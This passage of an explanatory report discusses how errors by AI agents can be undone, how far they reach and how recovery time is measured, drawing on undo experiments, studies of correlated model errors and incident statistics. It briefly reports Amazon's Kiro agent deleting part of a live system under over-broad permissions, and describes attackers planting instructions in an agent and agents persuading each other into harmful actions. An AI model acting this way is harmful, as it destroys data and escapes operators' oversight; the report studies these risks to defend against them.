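Waghmare and Sufi tested undo procedures using made-up files and databases on their own machines. In the file experiment, they compared three ways of undoing an agent's change to a text file that a colleague had then edited. The first restores the whole file as it was saved before the agent's edit. The second, a guard, does this only if nobody has touched the file since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compares the file before the agent's edit, after it and now, and removes only what the agent changed.

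Each combination ran on four versions of the file, which differed in character set and line endings. With no later edit, all three methods restored the original every time. When the colleague had edited a separate paragraph, restoring the whole file erased the colleague's work in all four cases, while the merge removed only the agent's change in all four. The guard made no change, so the colleague's work and the agent's mistake both remained. When the agent and the colleague had edited the same line, the merge also stopped and left the decision to a person.

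The database experiments used SQLite, a widely used database program. In one test, an agent created a table by mistake and somebody else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its starting state but also destroyed the new row. In another, the agent overwrote a value and somebody later changed a different row. The researchers had saved the old value and restored only that, so the later change survived. Their command restored the old value only if the agent's value was still there, so it did not overwrite a later change to the same row.

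| What happened after the agent's change | Undo method | Agent's change removed | Starting state matched | Later work kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague edited another paragraph | Restore the whole file | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| A colleague edited another paragraph | Three-way merge | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| A colleague edited the same line | Three-way merge | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
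| Someone added a row to the agent's table | Delete the table | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Someone added a row to the agent's table | Guard that checks first | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Someone changed another database row | Write back the old value | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

No method in the table both restores the starting state and keeps the later work, and none could, because the correct state includes any legitimate work done since the error. A restoration test that checks only for an exact match with the starting state would therefore pass the two methods that destroyed something and fail the two that got everything right. A better target is the state that would have existed if the agent had not acted, which is the baseline Krakovna and colleagues use for side effects. No backup contains that state, so the merge sometimes has to stop and request input.

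Git's own undo has similar gaps. The registry puts saving a new version in R1, the restorable class, because a documented command moves the project back by one version. In ordinary cases the command restored everything the researchers measured. But while Git is partway through a merge, which combines two lines of work, it keeps small marker files that record what it is merging. When the agent saved a version during a merge, the undo restored the files and the project's position but not the markers, in 2 of 2 cases. Everything looks right afterwards, but the next version saved would not record that the two lines of work had been joined.

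The same command did worse when a colleague had saved a version after the agent's. It moved the project back one version, removing the colleague's version and leaving the agent's in place. The colleague's file was still on disk, so a person could repair this, but an automated undo would have removed the wrong change and reported success.

These experiments show that each failure can occur with an undo that seems reasonable and a result that looks correct. They are small, and Waghmare and Sufi chose the cases to probe particular weaknesses, so the counts don't measure how often undo fails in ordinary use. All the later edits also came one after another, and nobody has shown with these procedures what happens when a colleague saves a file while the undo is running.

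It is not always possible to save a copy of a file before changing it. In the replays of recorded agent runs, 15 of the 59 tool calls that added text to a file met the conditions the researchers set for making a private copy first. All 15 simulated copies restored the file exactly.

### Closed tabs and lost drafts

An agent that works through a web browser can destroy a person's unsaved text by closing a tab. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into test pages that stored the text in different ways, closed the tab and tried to recover it. They used Firefox, Safari and Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based.

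| How the page stored the draft | Opening the address again, all three browsers | Restoring the closed tab, Chromium and Firefox | Restoring the closed tab, Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stored, plain text box | Empty | Full draft | Empty |
| Stored for the life of the tab | Empty | Full draft | Empty |
| Stored on the computer after every change | Full draft | Full draft | Full draft |
| Stored on the computer after the first edit only | First edit | Full draft | First edit |
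| Not stored, editor with formatting | Empty | Empty | Empty |

Each result comes from two drafts, each tried twice. In Chromium and Firefox, typing the address again would bring up an empty box, while using the browser's command to reopen the tab would restore the whole draft. Restarting either browser brought back only what the page had stored on the computer. An agent generally cannot tell from the outside how a page stores its drafts, so it has little basis for assuming that the text will come back after it closes a tab.

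The researchers operated Safari through its ordinary menus and the other two browsers through automation software, with different settings, so they cannot attribute the differences in the table to the browsers alone or conclude that Safari is worse in general. An empty box shows only that these two routes failed, and a specialist might still recover the text from the disk.

### Undoing a change to the agent itself

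Some companies use software that reads records of an agent's failures, rewrites the agent's instructions and deploys the new version once an automated check approves it. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, Wang and Qi (2026) measure how well undoing a bad rewrite works.

They use a quantity g to record whether the undo needs fresh approval. If the company kept the old version, it can simply write it back, and g is 0. If the old version is gone, the software has to generate a new version that behaves like the old one, the automated check has to approve it, and g is 1. The second quantity, restoration fidelity, measures how much of the old behaviour returns:

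ρ = the share of test tasks with the same outcome after the undo as before the change

Wang and Qi tested agents on simulated airline customer-service conversations, each with a pass or fail outcome. Language models do not give the same answer every time, so even an unchanged agent scores below 1 when compared with itself. They measured that score, ρ₀, and counted only scores below it as failures to restore.

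| | Stored copy (g = 0) | Regenerated undo (g = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 20 held-out test tasks, 4 runs each | 30 training tasks, 2 runs each |
| Undos tested | 1 | 3 |
| ρ₀, unchanged agent | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| ρ after the undo | 0.95 | 0.75, 0.83 and 0.90 |
| Difference, ρ − ρ₀ | 0.000 | −0.16 for the three together |
| 95% interval for the difference | −0.038 to 0.038 | −0.27 to −0.07 |

The stored copy restored the agent's behaviour to within ordinary variation. This was expected, because the restored instructions were identical to the originals, but it confirms that the measurement works. The regenerated undos changed the outcome of roughly one task in six beyond ordinary variation. They were close rewrites of one another, so they test only one kind of undo. Wang and Qi ran them on the training tasks, so the table's two columns are not directly comparable. The automated check refused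 all three, so the results show what would have happened if the company had installed them.

The agent's average score alone would have revealed much less. The original agent passed 61.7% of the training tasks and the regenerated versions passed between 51.7% and 56.7%, a difference that could be chance (its interval runs from −0.23 to 0.13). Restoration fidelity compares outcomes task by task, so it also detects when the agent fails tasks it used to pass and passes tasks it used to fail, which matters to a customer who relied on the old behaviour. Fidelity is still limited, because restoring an agent's own state doesn't reverse the bookings it changed in the meantime, so that state may no longer match the outside world.

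Wang and Qi consider it a weakness that an undo needs fresh approval, because the check that has to approve it is the one that approved the mistake. In a separate study of their own company's platform, they examined an AI judge that scores training data for variety and is supposed to give lower scores to data dominated by a few examples. In 9 of 37 configurations, it gave the same score however unbalanced the data were and reported no error. All nine used the smallest of the three models tested. Wang and Qi therefore propose that a company let changes go live without a person's approval only if it keeps the old version and has measured how reliable its check is.

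They tested this only for edits to an agent's written instructions, not for further training of a model, which can overwrite the previous version. The same reasoning would require the company to keep a copy of that version. Their result also does not show that the reverse commands a model writes for GoEx would fall short as often. A deleted calendar entry has one correct restoration, which software can check, but an agent's behaviour can drift in ways that show up only across many test conversations.

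## Blast radius: counting the systems and people affected

Undoing an error doesn't help the people it has already reached, so severity also depends on how many people it reached. The agent's permissions and the links between systems determine an error's potential reach, so an operator can work it out before anything goes wrong. After a failure, the operator can find the actual reach by checking logs and asking the people affected.

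### Permissions set the potential reach

*Bounded Agents* (2026), which deals with agents that hand work to other agents, gives a formal definition of potential reach. It is the set of resources that the agent has permission to use and whose score still fits within its budget:

score of the resource ≤ ceiling − budget already used

The infrastructure operator gives each resource a score from 0 to 1, and the software deducts that score from the agent's budget before each action runs. Suppose the booking company's agent has a budget of 0.5, one firm's calendar scores 0.1 and the whole database scores 0.9. The agent cannot touch the whole database in one action and has to stop after five calendars, so its worst error reaches 5 firms instead of 200. An agent that delegates work cannot pass on more scope or budget than it has, so an attacker who takes over a sub-agent can reach no more than its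 parent could.

The guarantee depends on the scores being accurate. If deleting a calendar also makes the accounting program issue refunds, the calendar's score is too low unless whoever set it anticipated the refunds.

An agent's potential reach can also be wider than the permissions it uses day to day. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) compare unused permissions with undrawn credit lines, which banks partly count as exposure because borrowers may draw on them when they are in trouble. Similarly, an agent may never use its right to close customers' accounts until an attacker plants instructions to do so. Nagaraj and Lee therefore count unused permissions, along with any way the agent could gain new ones.

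An operator may not know how much access an agent has. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro reportedly deleted and recreated part of a live system, causing a 13-hour disruption. According to Gizmodo's summary of a Financial Times report that relied on anonymous employees, Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change, but it was working with an engineer who had broader permissions. Amazon attributes the event to a misconfigured role and says the same problem could have occurred with any tool or with manual work. In both accounts, the permissions were broader than intended.

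The actual reach was small. According to GeekWire, Amazon says the disruption affected one service in one region. Two months earlier, a bug in Amazon's automation software had caused a 15-hour outage that hit Alexa, Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The two events lasted about equally long, so they would rate almost the same on duration alone.

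### What to count

Nagaraj and Lee define blast radius as the number of records, accounts, systems or dollars within an action's scope. These units are not interchangeable. The table below shows three hypothetical errors by the booking company's agent.

| Error | Records changed or exposed | Services disrupted | Rental firms affected | Members of the public affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes one firm's old search logs | 50,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
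| Changes a login setting, locking everyone out for an hour | 1 | 4 | 200 | 300 |
| Emails ten firms' customer lists to a stranger | 8,000 | 0 | 10 | 8,000 |

The deleted logs affected the most records, the login change the most services and firms, and the email the most members of the public. Records are the easiest to count, because a database reports how many rows a command changed, but here that count ranks the least harmful error first. Counting services helps engineers who need to know what to repair, but it leaves out disclosures. The number of firms affected matters for the company's contracts. Members of the public are the hardest to count because many have no account with the company, and some have never heard of it.

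The number of people affected is usually the best of these counts for comparing the harm of different errors. But someone who loses access for an hour and someone who permanently loses privacy each add one to the count, so an incident report should also give reversibility and recovery time. It should list each count separately, because adding 200 firms to 300 customers produces a number with no clear meaning, and some of the customers may be the firms' own staff.

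The number of complaints is a poor substitute for the number of people affected. Amazon points out that it received no customer inquiries about the Kiro event. That could mean the event harmed nobody, or that customers noticed a fault and waited without contacting Amazon.

### Scoring reach from the links between services

Large online systems usually consist of many small services that call one another. A dependency graph is a map of those calls, and it helps to predict where a fault will spread. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, use one to score repairs that a language model proposes for a faulty system. Their software, GuardedAct, tries each repair on a simulated copy of the services and computes

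B = the sum, over services s, of w(s) × p(s)

The sum covers the services within three links of the one the agent wants to change. The weight w(s) is the service's request traffic, scaled to between 0 and 1. Cai and colleagues call the other factor, p(s), a probability, but they calculate it as the share of the simulated period during which the service is degraded. A service counts as degraded if its slowest responses take over 50% longer than before or its error rate rises by more than 5 percentage points.

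Suppose the booking company's agent is about to restart a service that three others depend on, and the simulation runs for 60 seconds. The booking page has the most traffic, with a weight of 1.0, and is degraded for 30 seconds. The payment service has a weight of 0.6 and is degraded for 15 seconds. The invoicing service has a weight of 0.1 and is degraded for all 60 seconds.

B = 1.0 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.75

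Over 60 seconds, this equals 45 seconds of trouble on the booking page alone. B therefore combines how far the effects spread with how long they last, at least within the simulated minute. It can exceed 1 because it is a sum across services.

GuardedAct labels a score low, medium or high by comparing it with scores from 50 past incidents, with cut-offs at the 33rd and 66th percentiles. A low label means the repair scores lower than about two thirds of those incidents, so it could still do a lot of harm if the incidents were serious. A rule then uses the score to determine whether the agent may act without asking.

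An accurate result depends on a complete graph. If the graph leaves out a service with a weight of 0.8 that would fail for the whole minute, the software reports a B of 0.75 when it should be 1.55. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that graphs may be incomplete where services change quickly. They chose the three-link limit because effects further out made up less than 2% of the degradation in a pilot study, but their test application ran on only 30 small software units, and a larger system could have longer chains.

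The effects are also simulated. The copy replays the last five minutes of activity, so a repair the agent proposes at 3 a.m. is scored on night traffic, even if its effects last into the morning. Harm that begins after the simulated minute, such as a disk that slowly fills up, isn't counted.

Traffic is a rough stand-in for importance. If the company also runs a roadside emergency line with a weight of 0.02, losing it for the whole minute adds 0.02 to B, the same as 1.2 seconds of trouble on the booking page. An operator could replace the traffic weights with its own judgements of importance, but it would have to justify them.

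B would also cover only a small part of the possible harm from an agent that edits data or sends messages, because it registers slow responses and errors but not wrong data. In cases A to C, the emptied database would answer quickly and without errors, so B could be close to zero even though 200 firms' calendars were gone. B would not register the email in case D either. GuardedAct avoids this problem by limiting the model to five kinds of repair, such as restarting a service or restoring an earlier configuration, none of which deletes customers' records.

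### Outcomes that changed before the undo

A dependency graph is no help when the fault is in the agent's own instructions. Every service keeps running, but some customers get a different answer than they would have got before. Wang and Qi measure this kind of reach alongside restoration fidelity, which covers only how the agent behaves after an undo:

β = the share of test tasks whose outcome changed while the new version was live

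In one experiment, researchers gave a simulated airline agent rewritten instructions and compared its pass-or-fail results on 50 tasks with the original agent's. Repeated runs of the original agent differed on 8% of outcomes, which is the noise floor.

Three rewrites, all approved by the automated check, changed the outcomes of 24%, 28% and 24% of the 50 tasks. The average is 17 percentage points above the noise floor, with a 95% interval from 8 to 27 points. A fourth rewrite has no result because the researchers lost some of its test runs.

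Of the 38 changed outcomes, 20 went from pass to fail and 18 from fail to pass, so the average pass rate hardly changed. β counts improvements too, so it measures how many outcomes a change affects, not how much harm it does.

These outcomes can't be undone, because the customers already have their answers. The number of customers affected depends on how long the new version was live. If it handled 1,000 conversations that resembled the test tasks, about 170 would have ended differently for reasons beyond normal variation, perhaps half of them worse.

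Wang and Qi describe β as a lower bound because it covers only the test tasks. They say a company has to track real side effects, such as a refund the agent issued by mistake, where the agent's tools act. The pass-or-fail scoring also hides some changes. If the old agent refused a valid request and the new one cancels the wrong ticket, both fail the task and the outcome counts as unchanged. The estimate comes from three prompt edits in one simulated domain, so 17% is not a typical figure for live agents.

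### The same error in many copies

So far, each error has come from one agent. But if 200 rental firms each run their own agent on the same model, one flaw in that model could affect all 200 firms on the same day, even if each agent has access to only one firm.

Nagaraj and Lee make this argument mathematically. Their monograph, dated August 2026, is preliminary, and its parameters are illustrative. They split each agent's harm into a part caused by a shock that hits every agent at once and a part that varies independently from agent to agent. In one example, the shared shock has a size of 1 and a 3% chance of occurring, and the independent part averages 0.15. An agent's expected harm is then

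0.03 × 1 + 0.15 = 0.18

They also calculate expected shortfall, the average harm in the worst cases, here the worst 5%. In a large group, the independent parts average out to about 0.15 every time. The worst 5% of cases are therefore the ones that include the shock, which make up 3 of those 5 percentage points:

(0.03 / 0.05) × 1 + 0.15 = 0.75

Adding agents doesn't lower this figure, which was 0.752 in a simulation with 2,048 agents. If each agent instead had an independent 3% risk, expected harm would still be 0.18, but in a large group the worst 5% of cases would also be close to 0.18. In this example, sharing a model therefore makes the worst cases much worse without changing the average harm. This increases severity because 200 firms that fail together need the same engineers at the same time, and their customers have fewer other firms to turn to.

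In a separate simulation of 256 customer-service agents, Nagaraj and Lee estimated the reserve needed per agent to cover recoverable financial losses at the 99% level. It was $153 if the agents' errors were independent and $782 if the agents shared a model. A single agent needed $2,245, so pooling spread some of the risk even when the agents shared a model.

These results assume that copies of a model fail together. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving two-choice quiz questions to four small models from different developers. It measured the correlation between agents' errors, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means that both agents always err on the same questions. Copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.40 for different models. If two agents each get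 30% of questions wrong, both will be wrong on 9% of questions when their errors are independent, but on about 23% at a correlation of 0.68.

The researchers convert the correlation ρ into the number of independent agents that N copies are worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

At a correlation of 0.68, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents, and adding more copies never raises that figure above 1.5. This matters when a company has several copies check each other's work. The quiz contains common misconceptions, which may raise the correlation, and choosing an answer is much simpler than operating a booking system.

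Buying models from different companies prevents shared errors less than it might seem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models were more likely to agree when wrong, even if they came from different companies. If that pattern holds for agents, better models would make fewer errors, but a larger proportion of them would be shared.

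Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, cautions that some agreement is to be expected because certain questions are hard for every model. How much of it counts as excess depends on the baseline. The cause makes little difference to an error's reach, since a task that 200 firms' agents get wrong affects 200 firms whether the agents share a model or the task is hard for every model. The cause does matter for the remedy, because switching half the firms to another model won't help with a task that both models get wrong. Begin and colleagues asked all their models the same questions, so question difficulty alone doesn't explain why copies of one model agreed more than different models did.

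In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) question the broader case against using one algorithm everywhere. They doubt that doing so in areas such as hiring and lending raises the risk of shutting the same people out of every opportunity. A shared model can also make an agent's error easier to correct, because one fix by the developer can reach every copy.

### Limits on reach

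Separate accounts are the most direct way to limit the blast radius. The booking company could run its clean-up job once for each firm, using credentials that open only that firm's calendars. A wrong command would then delete one calendar instead of 200. But if the agent misreads the instructions the same way on every run, it will still delete all 200. Separate accounts therefore work best if somebody checks the first few results before the remaining runs start.

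Narrower permissions limit what a single run can do. In a test by Cai and colleagues, restricting the model to five kinds of repair, without the simulation, cut the share of previously healthy services it damaged from 25.6% to 14.2% and raised the share of faults it repaired from 64% to 78%. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that tighter limits also reduce what an agent can do. They did not make the agent less useful in this test, but it covered one application with five kinds of deliberately introduced fault, and a less predictable job might need actions outside the permitted list.

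The framework recommends several layers of limits, including a sandbox (an isolated area where the agent's program runs) and caps on network access, call rate and spending. A rate cap limits how far an error can spread before someone notices it. If an agent can change at most ten firms' calendars an hour and someone notices the error after two hours, the error has affected at most 20 firms. After the Kiro event, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. Like any approval rule, this makes an error less likely but doesn't limit its reach.

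Separation can also stop an error from passing between agents, for example through a shared file. Nagaraj and Lee model this as an outbreak in a large, randomly connected group, where each affected agent passes the problem to b others on average. If b is below 1, the outbreak dies out. Above 1, it can reach a share S of the group, where

S = 1 − e^(−bS)

When b is 2, S is about 80%. Splitting the agents into four isolated groups lowers S to 20%, and splitting them into 16 lowers it to 5%. These reductions hold only if the outbreak starts in one group, because an attacker who gets into every group at once can still reach 80% of the agents.

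The groups also have to be isolated from each other on every route a problem can spread by. Agents in separate accounts may still send each other messages, and one agent can talk another into a harmful action. Suppose an affected agent passes the problem to 0.8 others through shared software and to 0.4 others through messages. Neither route could sustain an outbreak alone, but together they give a b of 1.2, and an outbreak can reach about 31% of the group. Nagaraj and Lee assume that an agent persuaded by a message spreads the problem as widely as one with a technical fault. If a persuaded agent can spread it only through messages, the outbreak would die out. They have no measurements from real groups of agents.

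Staged release limits how many people a change reaches before somebody can judge it. A company gives the new version to a small share of users first and extends it only if nothing goes wrong. If the airline figure of 17% applied to a company with 10,000 similar conversations a day, a full release would change about 1,700 outcomes on the first day, while a release to 5% of conversations would change about 85. Wang and Qi did not test staged release, but their results support the reasoning because undoing a change leaves those outcomes in place.

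Their data also show how a first stage could miss the problem. The three rewrites fixed about as many tasks as they broke, so the average pass rate among the first 5% of users would look normal and the company would continue the rollout. It would be more likely to notice if it ran the old and new versions on the same test tasks and compared the results task by task. Companies can stage model upgrades as well. If the 200 rental firms switch to a new model over several weeks, a flaw that shows up in the first week affects only the firms that have already switched.

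## Recovery time: from the error to a restored service

An error's reach can keep growing until somebody notices it and stops the agent. Recovery therefore starts with two phases that come before any repair, discovery and stopping. Restoring the lost or altered data comes next. The last phase is reconciliation, in which people sort out whatever happened between the error and the repair. In case B, where an engineer restores a six-hour-old backup, the phases might look like this:

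| Phase | Starts | Ends | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Monday 09:00, the agent deletes the bookings | 10:10, a rental firm phones | 1 h 10 min |
| Stopping | 10:10 | 10:30, an engineer withdraws the agent's credentials | 20 min |
| Restoring | 10:30 | 13:00, the calendars are back | 2 h 30 min |
| Reconciling | 13:00 | Thursday 13:00, staff settle the last disputed booking | 72 h |

The engineers first heard of the problem at 10:10, so they could truthfully report that the incident lasted 2 hours 50 minutes. The service was back 4 hours after the error, but the last customer had to wait 76 hours. In the three days after the service returned, staff re-entered the bookings that the backup had missed, added the ones firms had written on paper that morning, and called customers who had ended up with the same van.

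Companies often measure different parts of this timeline under the same name. MTTR usually stands for mean time to recovery, but the R can also mean repair, resolve or respond. Rootly's *Incident metrics that matter*, from a company that sells incident software, gives the example of a fault that engineers roll back in 20 minutes and fix properly the next afternoon. Its recovery time is 20 minutes and its resolve time is more than a day. A team that switches from one definition to the other will see its MTTR change even if it handles incidents the same way.

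Customers may also believe their data is lost when it is intact. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter on running large services, describes a display fault that shows Gmail users an empty mailbox. If the fault lasts too long, they may conclude that their mail is gone. The company in case B should therefore tell the firms at 10:30 that a backup exists. Until they know, some of them will start rebuilding their calendars by hand, which will add to the reconciliation work.

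Stopping is a separate phase because emails an agent has queued, jobs it has scheduled and work it has passed to other agents can continue after somebody closes the program. In case B a single command did the damage, but an agent that emptied one calendar every two minutes would have emptied ten more in the 20 minutes it took to stop it. AWS's *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring*, Amazon's guidance for companies that run agents, recommends automatic cutoffs and rehearsed instructions that staff can follow without the agent's own software. It warns that some companies store their emergency procedures in systems that depend on that software.

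### Recovery objectives

System operators set limits on recovery time before anything goes wrong. The standard definitions appear in NIST's *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems*, which the US standards institute published in 2010:

- The maximum tolerable downtime is the total time that a system's owner is willing to accept for the disruption of a business process.
- The recovery time objective is the longest that one part of the system, such as a database, can stay unavailable before the effect on other systems and on the business becomes unacceptable.
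- The recovery point objective is the point in time before the disruption to which the organisation must be able to recover its data. It sets a limit on the data-loss window.

The recovery time objective normally has to be shorter than the maximum tolerable downtime, because people can't always resume work as soon as the system is back. If the rental firms can tolerate 12 hours of disruption, and re-entering the next day's bookings takes 5 hours, the database has to be running again within 7. The maximum tolerable downtime depends on the process. In NIST's invented example, an agency can go 72 hours without processing invoices but only 30 without preparing reports.

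A company could meet both objectives and still do badly after an agent's error. The recovery time objective limits how long a system is unavailable, but an agent that moves every booking to the wrong day causes no downtime. The recovery point objective has a similar gap, because a six-hour limit on data loss holds only if somebody notices the error at once.

Spending more may not help either. NIST notes that shorter recovery times cost more, and for the most important systems it suggests mirrored copies that can take over quickly. These work well after a fire or a hardware failure, but a mirror also copies an agent's deletion, so the company still needs its slower, separate backup.

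### How late is too late to notice

Suppose the booking company's storage service keeps deleted data for 7 days. An engineer can restore everything if somebody discovers the deletion on day 5. By day 9 the service no longer has the data, and the company can recover it only if it has an older backup.

The real deadline is earlier than day 7, because the restoration has to finish in time too:

latest safe discovery = retention period − time needed to restore

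Restoring a large database can use up most of a 7-day retention period, though for a small one the restoration time makes little difference. Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* (2024) puts the speed of restoration at about 10 million objects an hour, so a billion objects take 100 hours. To recover them all, somebody would have to notice the deletion within 68 hours of it. If they noticed after 5 days, 48 hours would be left, enough to restore about 480 million objects. These figures assume that the agent deleted everything at once and that nobody could extend the retention period. Google Cloud advises customers with very large stores to choose a retention period longer than 7 days.

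A company can use the same calculation to decide how often to review deletions. A weekly review is too slow for a 7-day retention period, because an error made just after one review is found just as the data expires. A review every three days leaves at least four days to restore the data.

Some errors take much longer to notice than others. An empty calendar prompts a phone call within hours, but a wrong price on a few hundred future bookings might go unnoticed until customers come to pay. GitLab's *Incident Metrics*, from the software company's staff handbook, sets a target for its own alerts to catch over 80% of the more serious incidents before the first customer reports them. An incident counts only if a linked alert went off no later than the moment somebody opened the incident record. This measure is useful for agents too, since it shows how often the company depends on its customers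 to find the agent's mistakes.

According to Partnership on AI, how quickly a company needs to detect an agent's failures depends on the stakes of the agent's actions, how reversible they are, and the agent's "affordances", meaning what its design lets it do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions. Detection here means automated monitoring that watches the agent as it works and either halts it or calls a person when something looks wrong. It needs to be fast when the stakes are high, because harm accumulates while nobody acts, and when actions are irreversible, because no later repair can make up for the delay.

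By this argument, the booking company needs different checks for different actions. An agent that drafts descriptions of vans could go a week between checks. One that deletes records needs a check well before the retention period ends, and a much faster one during opening hours, when customers are at the counter. Partnership on AI also recommends layering controls before an action, during it and across several steps. For an email to a stranger, as in case D, only a control before sending helps, though a fast detector can stop the next email.

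The framework gives examples of high and low need but no times, so an operator can't use it to decide whether ten minutes is fast enough. The retention period and the maximum tolerable downtime each provide a time limit. Partnership on AI says that the cost of monitoring can be comparable to that of running the agent, and that a badly calibrated monitor may overwhelm people with alerts or miss the failures that matter. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that restrictions alone, such as barring the agent from deleting anything, work only for failures somebody has predicted. That is a good reason to have some monitoring for every agent, but it doesn't show that every agent needs real-time monitoring.

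### Why the average misleads

Companies commonly summarise their record with the mean recovery time, but most incidents are short and a few are very long, so the mean depends mostly on the few. The VOID, a database of public incident reports that the software company Verica started in 2021, shows this skew. Its first report covered about 1,800 incidents at nearly 600 organisations, and 53% of them were over within two hours as far as outsiders could tell, according to InfoQ's *Analyzing Incident Data across Organizations*. A much longer incident, an update to some logs at the company Wistia, took 116 hours. Nash, who runs the database, says in *Rethinking Reliability* (2022) that it did not worry the company much. If a company had nine one-hour outages and one 116-hour log update in the same quarter, its mean would be 12.5 hours and its median 1 hour.

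Štěpán Davidovič, an engineer at Google, tested whether mean incident duration can show that a company is improving. His 2021 report, *Incident Metrics in SRE*, used the durations of real incidents at three companies, including Google. He randomly split each company's incidents into two groups, shortened every incident in one group by 10%, and compared the two means. He repeated this many times. The improvement was built into every run, so a good measure should nearly always have shown it.

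| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents in the full data set | 798 | 350 | 2,186 |
| Incidents in 2019 | 173 | 103 | 609 |
| Runs in which the mean got worse | 38% | 40% | 20% |
| Runs in which the mean fell by at least 15 minutes | 49% | 50% | 64% |

The incident counts come from Nash's *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (2022), and the results come from Blameless' *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For?*, a vendor's summary that quotes them. The mean moved in the wrong direction in two runs out of five at companies A and B, and less often at company C because it had more incidents. A company could easily conclude that a working tool doesn't work, or see its mean fall by chance after buying a useless one.

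Nash repeated the experiment with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies and got a similar result. The mean got worse about a third of the time. Nash adds in *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens* that only one company, which had thousands of incidents, came close to a usable mean, and even its result was sometimes wrong. More incidents would give a company better statistics, but no sensible company would want them for that reason.

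Not everyone concludes that companies should stop measuring duration. *Measuring Incident Duration*, by jabenninghoff, uses a separate simulation to estimate how many incidents it would take to detect an improvement. The simulation draws durations from a curve resembling company B's, with a median of about 70 minutes and 5% of incidents lasting longer than 548 minutes. It compares geometric means, which give long incidents less weight, and counts an improvement as detected only if the difference is statistically significant.

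| True cut in duration | Incidents before and after, each | Simulations that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 8% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 47% |
| 10% | 4,000 | 96% |
| 25% | 100 | 36% |
| 50% | 100 | 98% |

A company with 100 incidents a year would need 80 years to detect a 10% cut in recovery time, but only two years to detect a halving. Recovery times can therefore show a large change at one company or smaller differences across many, but they are nearly useless for measuring the modest gains that most new tools bring to a single company.

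The mean of the same curve is 153 minutes, more than twice the median, and about 73% of incidents are shorter than the mean. The longest tenth of incidents account for nearly half of all the time lost.

Customers are more likely to run into the long outages, because more people try to use a service during a ten-hour outage than during a ten-minute one. Brooker (2026) gives the average time that a customer who arrives during an outage waits for it to end:

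average wait = ½ × (mean + variance / mean)

The variance measures how spread out the durations are. On the curve above, customers wait about 365 minutes on average, although the operator's mean outage duration is 153 minutes. The formula includes a factor of one half because customers arrive partway through an outage. If every outage lasted exactly 153 minutes, they would wait 77 minutes on average, so the rest of the 365 minutes comes from the spread.

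### What to report instead

A median, a high percentile and the share of errors never recovered describe the record better than a mean. The median gives the typical case. A high percentile, such as the 95th, shows how bad the slow cases are, but with 20 incidents it is little more than the worst one or two, which a company might as well list individually. These figures don't solve the problem of detecting small improvements. According to jabenninghoff's summary, Davidovič found that the median and the 95th percentile also did poorly in the 10% test.

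GitLab, for example, reports its median recovery time over the past 30 days (which it still calls MTTR), the share of more serious incidents that it brought under control within 30 minutes, and the number that took more than 60. Thresholds like these are easy to explain and don't depend on how long the longest incident lasted. But GitLab stops the clock when engineers have contained the problem, so for agent errors a company would need a second set of figures that runs until the harm to customers has been repaired.

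Separating incidents by type also helps. Blameless suggests grouping them by severity or by how the company found out about them. For agents, grouping by class of action is probably more informative, because a median recovery time that mixes restored files with misdirected emails doesn't describe either kind of incident.

Duration is not a substitute for severity. Nash found no correlation between the two in about 7,000 incidents for which companies had published both, apart from tiny effects at two companies. The companies assigned the severity labels themselves, and the start and end times are often guesses, which would partly hide any real relationship. Even so, the finding is a reason not to treat a long recovery as a sign of a serious error without asking who was affected and how.

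### Recoveries that never finish

Some errors have no recovery time to report, because the repair is still under way or no repair is possible. Leaving them out makes recovery look faster than it is, since the hardest errors to repair are the most likely to be unresolved. Suppose the booking company's agent makes ten errors, and staff recover from seven of them after 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 24 hours. Of the other three, one is still open after 3 days and another after 10, and the last, emailing out the customer list, cannot be undone.

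| Counting rule | Median | Mean | Recovered within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the three unfinished cases | 3 hours | 5.9 hours | 100% |
| Keep all ten | 5 hours | Cannot be calculated | 70% |

The median can still be calculated because it needs only the order of the cases, and all three unfinished ones belong at the slow end. The mean can't be, because one of the ten recoveries never ends. Dropping the unfinished cases also rewards giving up. If staff had abandoned the 24-hour recovery, the mean of the remaining six would have fallen to 2.8 hours. De Vesine and Luck, engineers at the software company Datadog, warn that mean recovery times and raw incident counts create similar perverse incentives.

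Published benchmarks may have the same problem. *Learn from 50,000 incidents with the first Incident Benchmark Report* describes its data as incidents that companies "declared, managed and resolved" on FireHydrant's platform between 2019 and 2022, which would exclude incidents that were never resolved.

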